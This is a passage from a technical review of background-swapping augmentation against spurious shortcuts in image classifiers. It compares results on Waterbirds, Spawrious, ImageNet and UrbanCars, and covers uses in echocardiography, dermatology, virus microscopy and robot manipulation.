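Among the trained methods, AutoBackSwap came first in four of the six tasks. On the easy one-to-one task it came sixth of eight, slightly below standard training, which already did well there. On the hard many-to-many task it scored 2.4 points lower than Chang and colleagues' method, but its own results varied by 6.6 points between runs.

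Group DRO beat standard training on all the one-to-one tasks, where the shared background provides some pictures that break the correlation. It did worse than standard training on the many-to-many tasks, which have no such pictures.

Roder and Schweighofer also made their own dataset, Spurious Vehicles, with 4,096 generated pictures of sedans, minivans, SUVs and pickup trucks. The urban, highway, rural and off-road settings are arranged as in the many-to-many tasks. Over three runs, standard training scored 9.5% in the worst group, and no reweighting method did better. AutoBackSwap scored 87.2% and the method of Chang and colleagues 87.5%.

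The two methods that edit the objects or backgrounds are therefore about equally good on generated pictures, and AutoBackSwap has a large lead only on Waterbirds without its rare groups. Its more general advantage is that, unlike Chang and colleagues' method, it doesn't need a mask for every training picture.

The last two columns of the Spawrious table show CLIP and Qwen3-VL, which had no training on the dataset. Qwen3-VL is a chat-style model, and its prompt included an instruction to ignore the background. Both models beat every trained method on three of the six tasks. On Waterbirds, however, CLIP scored only 31.5% in the worst group and Qwen3-VL 70.6%. Without the instruction, Qwen3-VL did much worse.

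Roder and Schweighofer attribute the contrast to the models' training data, which contains many dogs and has weaker links between breeds and backgrounds. The class names may also matter, because "corgi" is common in captions, while "waterbird" may match a picture of water almost as well as a picture of a duck. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show how the best models of late 2026 would do.

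### An independent test with exact masks

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, provides the closest thing to an independent replication. The study tests background swapping in general, not AutoBackSwap. It uses exact edits of the Waterbirds pictures, which avoid the errors of a detector, and a penalty when the network's prediction changes between the original picture and the edited one. The worst-group results on the full dataset agree well with the earlier ones:

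| Method | Roder and Schweighofer | Alavi |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.9% | 74.1% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 86.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.7% | 92.2% |
| Background swapping | 93.0% | 94.0% |

Alavi also tried a version that needs no exact masks. A language model examines what the classifier's mistakes have in common and proposes a change, such as a different background, which an image editor then makes. With this version, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only 80.0%. On the hard Spawrious tasks, it rose from 55.1% to 73.2% (one-to-one) and from 34.1% to 46.5% (many-to-many).

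The edits damaged the object in at most 0.3% of cases, but only 14 to 43% of the accepted edits changed the type of background. The rest kept the old correlation, so the editor was the weak step. Alavi's baselines on Spawrious differ a lot from those of Roder and Schweighofer. Roder and Schweighofer stopped training early, while Alavi used the last pass through the data, so scores are comparable only within each study.

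### ForAug on ImageNet

Nauen and colleagues trained ten networks on ImageNet with and without ForAug. When combined with light conventional augmentation, ForAug raised accuracy on ordinary test photographs by up to 6 points. With strong augmentation, a large vision transformer still gained 3.1 points, but two smaller ones, DeiT-S and DeiT-B, gained nothing. ForAug did help these two when they were trained further on narrower datasets, such as types of aircraft or breeds of pet. Across all the transformers, gains on such datasets reached 7.3 points.

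ForAug also helped on harder test sets. ImageNet-A contains real photographs chosen because an earlier network misclassified them, and ImageNet-R contains paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet objects. ViT-B, a mid-sized vision transformer, gained 16.0 points on ImageNet-A, 10.3 on ImageNet-R, and 11.2 on photographs damaged by noise, blur and similar effects. These gains show that the networks became more robust in general, but they don't show that the networks rely less on the scene, because none of these sets isolates the background.

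Two other tests, ImageNet-9 and CounterAnimal, are more specific. On both, ForAug narrowed the accuracy gap between usual and unusual backgrounds for every transformer, mostly by raising accuracy on the unusual ones. The ImageNet-9 result is flawed because Nauen and colleagues compared composites that had random-class backgrounds with original photographs, instead of with composites that had same-class backgrounds. Training on composites should raise accuracy on composites, which would narrow this gap even if the network relied on the background as much as before.

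CounterAnimal avoids this problem because its photographs are unedited. But its hard photographs differ from the easy ones in more than the background, and ForAug varies the size and position of objects as well as the background, so some of the improvement may come from getting better at recognising small or off-centre animals.

The results on the *Corner Cases* test allow a better comparison, because both of its conditions use pasted objects. The last two columns of this table give the loss in accuracy when a medium-sized object in the centre moves from its own infilled background to a random one, calculated from Nauen and colleagues' results:

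| Network | ImageNet-R, without ForAug | ImageNet-R, with ForAug | Loss on random backgrounds, without ForAug | Loss on random backgrounds, with ForAug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 41.6% | 49.8% | 25.5 points | 18.6 points |
| ViT-B | 38.4% | 48.7% | 24.2 points | 17.7 points |
| ViT-L | 36.8% | 46.0% | 21.4 points | 17.2 points |
| DeiT-S | 43.0% | 43.8% | 25.7 points | 20.5 points |
| Swin-S | 39.1% | 44.1% | 20.1 points | 20.6 points |
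| ResNet-50 | 40.5% | 43.7% | 21.4 points | 20.0 points |

For the first four networks, ForAug reduced the loss by about a fifth to a quarter. It made little difference for ResNet-50 and none for Swin-S, another kind of transformer. With the smallest objects, ViT-L's loss grew from 18.0 to 20.1 points, although its accuracy improved on both kinds of background.

An earlier version of the ForAug paper claimed, based on tests with composites like those in training, that the method completely removed the dependence on background. The *Corner Cases* results show that much of this dependence remains. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable in this test because an infilled background still contains clues to the class of the object removed from it, and a random background doesn't provide those clues.

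Nauen and colleagues also measured how strongly heat maps focus on the object:

$$\text{foreground focus} = \frac{\text{object's share of the heat map}}{\text{object's share of the picture}} .$$

Focus is the share of a heat map's importance that falls on the object, divided by the share of the picture that the object fills. An object that fills 20% of the picture and receives 50% of the importance has a focus of 2.5. ForAug raised the focus of almost every network. This fits the other results but adds little to them, since heat maps are weak evidence of what a network relies on.

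### Why ForAug improved accuracy when earlier swapping did not

Ryali and colleagues found no gain from swapped backgrounds in training with labels, but they used a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where ForAug also gained little. The same network gained much more from ForAug when it had less data:

| Dataset | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 with ForAug |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78.3% | 78.8% |
| TinyImageNet | 77.8% | 81.0% |
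| CIFAR-100 | 76.3% | 79.8% |
| iNaturalist | 55.3% | 63.6% |

This suggests that composites help mainly by adding variety when a network would otherwise overfit. The vision transformers' results fit this explanation. Unlike a ResNet, a vision transformer isn't built to treat an object the same way wherever it appears, so it has to learn this from examples. Without ForAug, the larger transformers also did worse than the smallest. On medium-sized, centred objects with their own backgrounds, ViT-S scored 56.8%, ViT-B 51.5% and ViT-L 42.7%. ForAug raised these scores by 9.4, 13.8 and 16.3 points, so the network that started lowest gained the most.

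Changing the objects' positions and sizes probably accounts for only a small part of ForAug's gains, since pasting objects back onto their own backgrounds helped little on TinyImageNet. ForAug also ends training on unedited photographs, but this probably doesn't explain why its results differ from those of Ryali and colleagues, who saw no benefit from refitting the classifier on unedited photographs.

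Accuracy on ordinary photographs is a poor measure of whether the shortcut is gone. DeiT-S gained no accuracy on ImageNet, yet its drop in accuracy on random backgrounds shrank by 5.2 points. Swin-S became more accurate on several test sets, but its drop on random backgrounds stayed the same.

### Pasted, generated and unedited test pictures

The highest scores come from the least realistic tests. Waterbirds consists of composites, and AutoBackSwap trains only on composites, so Waterbirds results can't show whether this training lowers accuracy on real photographs. Training only on composites did lower ForAug's accuracy on real photographs, until Nauen and colleagues mixed in unedited ones.

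The Spawrious results address part of this objection. The test pictures have no seams or infilled holes, and AutoBackSwap averaged 86 to 97% on them, so the network can't have depended heavily on traces of the pasting. But generated pictures are easier than photographs in other ways. SAM 3 almost never missed the dog, and the prompts for Spurious Vehicles specified consistent framing and viewpoints. A detector trained on 400 pictures would probably make more mistakes in a crowded photograph.

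Waterbirds, Spawrious and Spurious Vehicles also test only new combinations of familiar objects and backgrounds. For example, a network trained on separate images of bulldogs and jungles is tested on a bulldog in a jungle. Real applications may also include kinds of background that never appeared in training.

The choice of object and background combinations strongly affects the score. On Spawrious, classifiers with standard training scored 89.1% on the easy one-to-one task and 34.5% on the medium one. In *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, Li (2026) measured this effect with objects and backgrounds cut from photographs. Li paired eight kinds of object with eight kinds of background, used 20 ImageNet classifiers to find the hardest pairing, and then tested it on 20 other classifiers and 1,600 new photographs.

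Before using the second set of 20 classifiers, Li tested them on pictures with each object pasted back onto its own background. Accuracy changed by more than one percentage point for six classifiers, even though the object and background were the same, so Li excluded those six. The other 14 averaged 50.3% accuracy on random pairings of object and background, and 43.7% on the hardest pairing.

Two combinations, aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea, caused most of the drop. On the first set of photographs, the score for aeroplanes was 51 points lower on buildings than on plain grey, but only about 5 points lower on sky. The score for dogs fell by no more than about 2 points on any background. The test only required naming "dog", not the breed, but the result suggests that a benchmark made only of dogs may understate the problem.

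Li found no two classifiers that reliably swapped order on the hardest pairing. A benchmark's choice of backgrounds may therefore affect classifiers' scores more than their ranking, which would make comparisons between methods more trustworthy than any single score.

Unedited test pictures are the best evidence of how a classifier will perform on real photographs. On such pictures, ForAug showed smaller differences on CounterAnimal, SPIRE made a modest gain on photographs of unusual arrangements, and Decompose-and-Compose made a larger gain on MetaShift. Generated pictures are the next best evidence, because they differ in style from the composites used in training. Pasted pictures are the weakest evidence of performance on real photographs, but they are the best test of whether a classifier relies on the background, because the experimenter can change the background and leave the object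 alone.

### Whether another shortcut takes over

Most of these tests contain one shortcut, but real photographs can contain several. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset with two. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each training picture shows a car pasted onto an urban or rural scene, with a second object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The scene and the second object each match the car 95% of the time, independently of each other, so both match in 90.25% of the pictures and neither does in 0.25%.

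Worst-group accuracy mostly reflects the 0.25% of pictures in which both the scene and the second object are unusual. To assess each shortcut separately, Li and colleagues measured how far accuracy falls when only the scene is unusual, when only the second object is unusual, and when both are. They found that many methods reduce one of these losses but increase another.

They also found a shortcut in ImageNet. Many training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, and networks learned to associate the watermark with cartons. Adding a similar watermark to every test picture lowered a ResNet-50's overall accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%, but raised its accuracy on cartons by 40 points.

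Training a ResNet-50 on pictures repainted in different artistic styles weakens its reliance on texture. A model trained this way gained 52 points on cartons, and by this measure it relied more on the watermark. But its total loss from the watermark was smaller, 17.3 points instead of 26.7, so the conclusion depends on the measure. In their overview of the ImageNet results, Li and colleagues also present background augmentation as weakening one shortcut and strengthening others.

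Alavi gives a simple explanation. In a linear model, the object and each shortcut cast a vote, and a picture gets the right label if the total is positive:

$$M = s_{\text{object}} + \sum_{\text{helpful}} s_j - \sum_{\text{misleading}} s_j , \qquad s_j = \log\frac{\rho_j}{1-\rho_j} .$$

$\rho_j$ is the share of training pictures in which shortcut $j$ agrees with the label. Swapping backgrounds in every training picture removes the background's vote. Suppose the background agrees 95% of the time, which gives it a vote of 2.9, and a watermark agrees 90% of the time, which gives it 2.2. If the bird's own vote is 2.0, the totals are:

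| Test picture | Before swapping | After swapping backgrounds | After also removing the watermark's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither shortcut misleads | 7.1 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| Only the background misleads | 1.3 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| Only the watermark misleads | 2.7 | −0.2 | 2.0 |
| Both mislead | −3.1 | −0.2 | 2.0 |

Before swapping, the background in the third row happened to favor the correct class and outweighed the misleading watermark. After swapping, the network gives the watermark no more weight than before, but only the bird now counts against it, and the network makes a mistake. The lowest total still rises, from −3.1 to −0.2, so the worst case improves even though one group gets worse.

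Alavi found this pattern in a ResNet-50 trained on a version of Waterbirds with a watermark. Swapping backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. Editing both the background and the watermark raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

The side effect was much larger when the object was hard to recognise. In a test on small pictures of cats and dogs with eight artificial shortcuts, editing four of the shortcuts lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on pictures where only the other four were misleading. On UrbanCars, editing both the scene and the second object raised worst-group accuracy from 20.0% to 94.1% and closed all three of Li and colleagues' gaps.

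The effects of separate shortcuts may not always simply add up. *MiMu* (2025) tested background and watermark shortcuts together and found that performance fell between the levels for each shortcut alone. One explanation it offers is that the network relies partly on the weaker shortcut, and therefore less on the stronger one.

Background swapping is also more sensitive to wrong labels when another shortcut remains in the pictures. When Alavi put a bird of the other class in 5% of the edited pictures but kept the old label, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. In those pictures the bird doesn't match the label but the watermark usually does, so the network learns to rely more on the watermark than on the bird. A mask that picks out the wrong object could have a similar effect. The wrong labels did less harm when Alavi edited both shortcuts.

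These experiments work because the researchers know every shortcut in advance. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that checking for known shortcuts can't show whether a model has switched to an unknown one. A model that scores well on unusual backgrounds may therefore still rely on a different shortcut.

### Accuracy lost where the background helps

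AutoBackSwap's average accuracy on Waterbirds was 95.0%, slightly above the 93.6% for standard training. Ignoring the background may still have reduced accuracy on pictures with matching backgrounds, where Chang and colleagues found losses. Half of the test pictures have a misleading background, and gains on those can outweigh such losses in the average.

The loss in accuracy depends on how easily the object can be recognised on its own. On Alavi's version of Waterbirds with a watermark, standard training scored 98.9% on test pictures with the same correlations as the training set. After editing both shortcuts, even the worst group scored 98.2%, so the average loss on such pictures can hardly have exceeded 0.7 points. The loss was small because a pretrained network can recognise these birds without either shortcut.

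The pictures of cats and dogs were much harder. With four shortcuts available, a network trained from scratch scored 99.2% as long as the correlations held, while using the animal alone gave only about 73%. Giving up the shortcuts therefore lowers accuracy by about 26 points if the correlations hold, and raises worst-group accuracy from 0% to 70.9% if they don't.

ForAug mostly avoids this loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs by keeping unedited ones in training. On the *Corner Cases* test, DeiT-S's accuracy on small, centred objects fell slightly when they were on their own backgrounds, from 46.3% to 44.7%, but rose from 13.1% to 15.6% when they were on random backgrounds.

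## Use in medical imaging, microscopy and robotics

The background is the scenery in a photograph of a bird, the text on the screen in a heart scan, the patient's skin in a picture of a mole, and mostly the table for a robot. These backgrounds differ in how easily a program can separate them from the foreground and in how much the task depends on them. Text on a screen is easy to remove and contains little information about the heart. The skin around a mole is harder to remove, and doctors sometimes use it in their diagnosis.

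### Heart ultrasound

An echocardiogram shows the heart inside a wedge-shaped area, the sector, on a black screen with patient data and measurements around it. *BackMix* (Bransby, Beqiri and colleagues, 2024) trained a ResNet-18 to recognise which of four standard views of the heart a frame shows. Some of the text tends to appear with particular views, so the network can identify the view from the text instead of the heart. (Wang and colleagues use the same name for a separate method for open-set recognition.)

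The program cuts out the sector and pastes it onto the background of another random training frame. The hole left by that frame's own sector only needs to be filled with black, which Roder and Schweighofer call trivial compared with filling holes in natural images. The scanner draws the sector on a black screen and adds the text, so the composite looks much like a frame a scanner could have produced. This is about as close as pasting gets to meeting Ilse and colleagues' condition for an exact intervention.

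Bransby and colleagues trained on 14,569 frames from one medical centre in Boston. They tested on other patients from the same centre and on 2,565 frames of healthy volunteers from 18 sites in 15 countries:

| Background during training | Accuracy, same centre | Accuracy, other sites |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.7% | 88.7% |
| Black | 96.2% | 89.8% |
| Random noise | 95.5% | 89.3% |
| Shuffled pixels | 96.6% | 89.9% |
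| From another frame | 96.9% | 92.4% |

Swapping backgrounds lowered the score by 0.8 points at the original centre, where the text helps, and raised it by 3.7 points elsewhere. Blacking out the text raised it much less, presumably because a network trained on black screens doesn't learn to ignore text, whereas one trained on swapped backgrounds does, since every frame contains text that doesn't help it classify the image. The other sites also differ in their scanners and patients, so the 3.7 points don't directly measure reliance on the text.

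The masks came from automatic software, and a person checked them. To see how many were necessary, Bransby and colleagues made composites from only part of the training set and left the other frames unedited:

| Share of frames with masks | Accuracy, other sites |
|---|---|
| None | 88.7% |
| 1% | 90.3% |
| 5% | 90.8% |
| 10% | 90.4% |
| 20% | 91.2% |
| 50% | 91.7% |
| All | 92.4% |

About 146 masks, or 1% of the full set, gave over 40% of the full gain. This is surprising because the text still predicts the view almost perfectly when 99% of the frames are unedited. One possible reason is that the views are easy to tell apart by the heart itself, so the network needs only a few edited frames to rely less on the text.

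When few frames have masks, the method can also give the composites more weight in the training loss. If $f$ is the share of frames with masks, each composite gets the weight $1 + \lambda(1-f)$ and each unedited frame gets $1 - \lambda f$, which keeps the average weight at 1. With 5% masks and $\lambda = 1$, a composite gets a weight of 1.95 and an unedited frame 0.95. This raised accuracy from 90.8% to 91.4%, but choosing a different 5% of the frames changed the result by about as much.

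### Skin lesions

Dermatologists photograph moles and other lesions through a dermatoscope, a lit magnifying lens. Attia and Mukherjee (2026), in *CAMEO*, list three shortcuts that a classifier could use in these pictures. One diagnosis may appear more often on lighter skin. The lens darkens the corners in a pattern that differs between devices, and therefore between clinics. Doctors also tend to put a ruler beside the lesions that worry them, so rulers in the pictures are associated with cancer.

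Their classifier separates melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from everything else. It had 774 training images of each class from HAM10000, a public collection with mostly light-skinned patients. The program finds the lesion without human outlines and repaints the skin:

1. It computes two heat maps of the classifier's evidence, one of them a class-activation map, and erases the upper right corner of both, where the ruler usually lies.
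2. It averages the maps, keeps the top 40% of the pixels, removes the outer margin, and slightly enlarges the largest remaining region.
3. It leaves this region unchanged and paints synthetic skin around it, in one of the six tones of the Fitzpatrick scale that doctors use. The paint has some texture, and the edge is soft.
4. It trains a new classifier on the originals and composites of both classes.

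The main test repaints the skin in 342 test images, half of them melanomas, and measures accuracy. The first four rows of this table are single runs of earlier versions, and the last two are averages over five runs:

| Training | Original test images | Test images with repainted skin |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion recoloured, skin unchanged | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Skin repainted with texture | 82.7% | 81.0% |
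| Both edits | 82.7% | 79.2% |
| Skin repainted in one flat colour | 78.7% | 56.4% |
| Standard, with balanced classes | 82.7% | 74.5% |
| CAMEO, final version | 83.6% | 81.5% |

Repainting the skin gave a score of 81.0% and editing only the lesion gave 79.2%, a difference of six images. Recolouring the lesion also left almost no drop between the two test sets, so this comparison is weak evidence that the skin has to change. The five-run comparison, in which CAMEO reduced the drop from 8.2 points to 2.1, is stronger evidence. In another test, which showed each lesion in six skin tones, the diagnosis changed in 5.4% of cases instead of 19.8%.

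Both tests favour CAMEO, though, because their composites use the same kind of mask and paint as its training images. Neither has a control with each patient's own skin tone painted back, so some of the 8.2 points may come from the editing. Random backgrounds scored 81.6%, so realistic tones made no measurable difference.

On 100 real photographs of darker skin, accuracy rose only from 64% to 66%. A network trained in the ordinary way on all 6,998 available images, without balancing the classes, reached 82%. It did much worse on the original test images, at 74.3%, but the additional real photographs seem to have improved accuracy on darker skin far more than the synthetic skin did.

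The flat colour did much more harm here than simple fills did in AutoBackSwap. Attia and Mukherjee think it became a new shortcut. Unlike the final version, the earlier one did not edit both classes equally, so the colour may have predicted the label. A variant of the final version shows the same risk. It added composites only to the melanomas, so 88% of them had synthetic skin and none of the other lesions did. Its accuracy on the original test images was 79.5%, compared with 83.6% when both classes had composites.

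Poor masks are also a bigger problem in a dataset this small. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the masks scored 0.42 for overlap with dermatologists' outlines, while simply selecting the dark pixels scored 0.55. The overlap was below 0.1 in 4.1% of images. At that rate, about 32 of the 774 melanoma images would lose nearly the whole lesion but keep the label "melanoma".

To find unreliable heat maps, the program adds faint noise to each picture and checks whether the map changes. About a quarter of the maps changed. Attia and Mukherjee keep these pictures and make two composites from each instead of one, because they expect the classifier to rely most on the background in them. This also doubles the influence of the least reliable masks, and they haven't compared this approach with leaving those pictures out.

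### Whether the surrounding skin matters

Maron, Hekler and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing the Impact of Confounding Factors on Skin Cancer Classification*, removed the surrounding skin entirely from both training and test images. For classifiers trained on HAM10000, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on melanomas and harmless moles) fell from 89.4% to 87.6% on new images from the same source, but rose from 57.6% to 69.9% on images from other sources.

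Most of the gain came from one Portuguese hospital, where balanced accuracy rose from 63.2% to 84.4%. Many of that hospital's pictures have black corners from the lens. Cropping these off, without deliberately removing any other skin, raised the unsegmented classifiers to 79.6%, so the corners caused most of the harm from the background. On images from two German hospitals, removing the skin lowered balanced accuracy from 75.7% to 71.1%, which Maron and colleagues suspect was due to bad masks.

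The skin around a lesion can be useful for diagnosis. Maron and colleagues mention that extra blood vessels around a lesion, and sun-damaged or aged skin, are associated with a higher risk of cancer. In *AI-based localization and classification of skin disease with erythema*, classifiers given the whole image beat those given only the lesion on most measures in two of three dermoscopy datasets. However, those tests used the datasets' own test images, so the advantage could also come from shortcuts.

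Repainting the skin raises another problem, because a lesion's appearance depends on the skin around it. Attia and Mukherjee note that inflammation often looks purple, brown or grey on dark skin instead of red. A red patch cut from light skin and pasted onto dark skin may therefore look unlike any real patient's inflammation. They propose extending the method to inflamed skin, where this problem would matter more than for melanoma.

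### Viruses under the electron microscope

Srivastava and colleagues used background swapping mainly to get more training data. One of their two datasets has 762 training images of respiratory viruses, and the other has 499 training images of six viruses, with the particles outlined by people. Every image contains only one type of virus, so a detector could in principle recognise the virus by the debris and stain around it, but they didn't measure whether this happens.

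As described earlier, their method, Bg-Mix, enlarges an empty square of background, blacks out the particles or fills their places smoothly. It then pastes particles from another image with either hard or slightly blurred edges, following one of six placement rules. They tested all 36 combinations on the first dataset. The baseline had an average precision of 55.7, and these are the average gains for each placement rule, calculated from their results:

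| Particles | Position | Background | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one image | Original | Any class | +2.0 |
| From one image | Original | Same class | +1.2 |
| One class, several images | Random | Any class | +0.4 |
| One class, several images | Random | Same class | +0.6 |
| Any class, several images | Random | Any class | +0.4 |
| At least one of every class | Random | Any class | +1.3 |

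Keeping the particles in their original positions worked best, perhaps because their arrangement, such as clumping, is informative about the sample. Pasting with hard edges improved results by 1.1 points on average, and pasting with blurred edges by 0.8. That small difference fits the earlier finding that seams do little harm when many of the training images are unedited.

The best of 36 combinations gained 2.6 points, but it appears to have been selected on the same test images used to measure the gain, and the average gain was only 1.0. The same settings gained 3.3 points with a second detector, which is stronger evidence. On the other dataset, Bg-Mix gained 0.8 points with each detector, while ordinary copy-paste lost 1.8 with one and gained 2.6 with the other.

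The best share of images to edit can also differ widely between small datasets. Editing 25 to 75% of the images helped on the first dataset, but editing more than 1% lowered the score on the second. With the validation images set aside, 1% of the second dataset is about four images in each pass through the data.

Resizing the pasted objects helps with photographs but would be risky with virus particles, because viruses differ in size and, at a known magnification, their size helps identify them. Enlarging an empty square to use as a background magnifies the background but not the particles, which may be why it was the least effective of the three ways to obtain a background.

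### Robot manipulation

A robot policy is a network that turns camera images into movements. It usually learns from recorded demonstrations, so the label is a movement instead of a class. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, trained an existing policy on one task filmed from one camera position and a second task filmed from another. When they asked for the second task with the camera in the first position, the robot did the first task.

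Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions, raised success on such mismatched requests from 20% to 75%. A related experiment used image editing to swap the objects between scenes. The score for how strongly the robot followed the scene instead of the instruction fell from 0.8 to 0.25. More variety lowered success when it was tied to the task. With ten camera positions, each used for a single task, success on new combinations fell to zero. The next-class composites of ImageNet-9 failed for the same reason.

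Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboAug*, swap the background and keep everything that determines the movement. This includes the robot arm, the object, the container it goes into and any obstacle in the way. The program works as follows:

1. A person draws boxes around these things in one frame per task, which takes about a minute.
2. Grounding DINO proposes boxes in the first frame of every other demonstration, and another model matches their contents to the reference boxes.
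3. SAM 2, an earlier version of SAM 3, traces the outlines and follows them through the video.
4. Stable Diffusion 3 generates complete scenes from descriptions, based on 500 background templates of wood, stone and composite surfaces.
5. The program pastes the original pixels of the task region onto a generated scene and keeps the recorded movement as the label.

Because the generator makes a whole scene, there is no hole to fill. Training also includes a loss that pushes the network towards similar features for the same object in different images. Each task had 50 real demonstrations and 250 edited ones. The tests combined new backgrounds, new lighting and irrelevant objects on the table:

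| Robot | No augmentation | Best competing method | RoboAug |
|---|---|---|---|
| UR-5e, one arm | 9% | 31% | 47% |
| AgileX, two arms | 16% | 34% | 60% |
| Tian Gong 2.0, humanoid | 19% | 42% | 67% |

When only the background was new, the success rate rose from 21% to 68% on the UR-5e and from 17% to 70% on the AgileX. These trials took place at real tables, which avoids the problem of testing on pasted pictures. In a separate test on two tasks, the success rate was 15% with neither the new backgrounds nor the extra loss, 33% with the loss alone, 55% with the backgrounds alone, and 68% with both.

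A bad mask can do more harm in robotics than in classification. If the mask misses the object, the new background covers the object but the recorded movement stays the same, so the policy learns to grasp at empty space. Tracking the mask from frame to frame can also spread one error through a whole video. Masks from a detector alone gave a success rate of 55%, compared with 68% for RoboAug's masks and 75% for hand-made masks. With only 20 attempts per task, the difference between RoboAug's masks and hand-made ones could be due to chance.

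Here, too, more composites help only up to a point. On one bowl-stacking task, three to eight edited demonstrations for each real one worked well, but performance fell quickly above fifteen. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, also found that too much generated video makes training unstable. They choose the share of generated video before training by measuring how consistent the mixed dataset's features are.

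### Light and contact

Pasting can't reproduce how an object and its surroundings affect each other. In *Physically-Based Lighting Generation for Robotic Manipulation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain that a lamp changes the whole scene and that nearby objects cast shadows on one another. Their robot, trained under white light, put a square nut on a peg in 85% of attempts but never succeeded under strong side light. They estimated the shape and material of everything in the training scenes and recalculated the light for the whole picture, which raised success under side light to 40%.

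An object pasted into a new scene keeps its original lighting and casts no shadow on the table. *ConCent* (2026), which renders objects separately from the scene, adds approximate shadows by placing virtual lights at random and projecting each object onto the table. Objects in contact also need to overlap correctly. *DexStitch* (2026) replaces a human hand in a video with a rendered robot hand. If the robot were simply pasted on top, it would cover the object it is holding, so the program estimates which fingers touch the object from behind and draws the object over them.

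RoboAug mostly avoids the second problem because it cuts the hand and the object from the same frame, which keeps their overlap correct. It still loses the shadow on the table, but this apparently did limited harm. On one task with new lighting, RoboAug succeeded 75% of the time and the best competing method 30%, although neither had trained on changed lighting. The missing shadow would matter more if a robot used shadows to judge its gripper's height above the table.

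### When to keep the background

Swapping the background removes information that the task needs if:

- experts use the surroundings themselves, such as blood vessels or sun damage around a mole;
- the object has to be compared with its surroundings, as when a doctor judges redness against healthy skin or a microscopist judges size against a scale;
- the right movement depends on something in the background, such as an obstacle or the edge of a table;
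- the border is part of the evidence, as with a melanoma that fades irregularly into the skin;
- the object is hard to recognise alone, and its link with the background will also hold where the model is used.

In the first four cases, it may be enough to count more of the picture as foreground, as RoboAug does with containers and obstacles. For a skin classifier, each cutout could include a band of real skin around the lesion and still leave out the ruler and the dark corners. In the last case, unedited pictures are probably the better choice.

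To check whether a background is useful, researchers can train a classifier on backgrounds alone and test it at hospitals that supplied no training images. If it fails there, the background was probably a local shortcut. Success is harder to interpret, because hospitals can share a shortcut. Maron and colleagues suspect that classifiers trained on either of their two image collections associated black corners with melanoma. Recognizing that these corners come from the lens requires knowledge of dermatoscopes.
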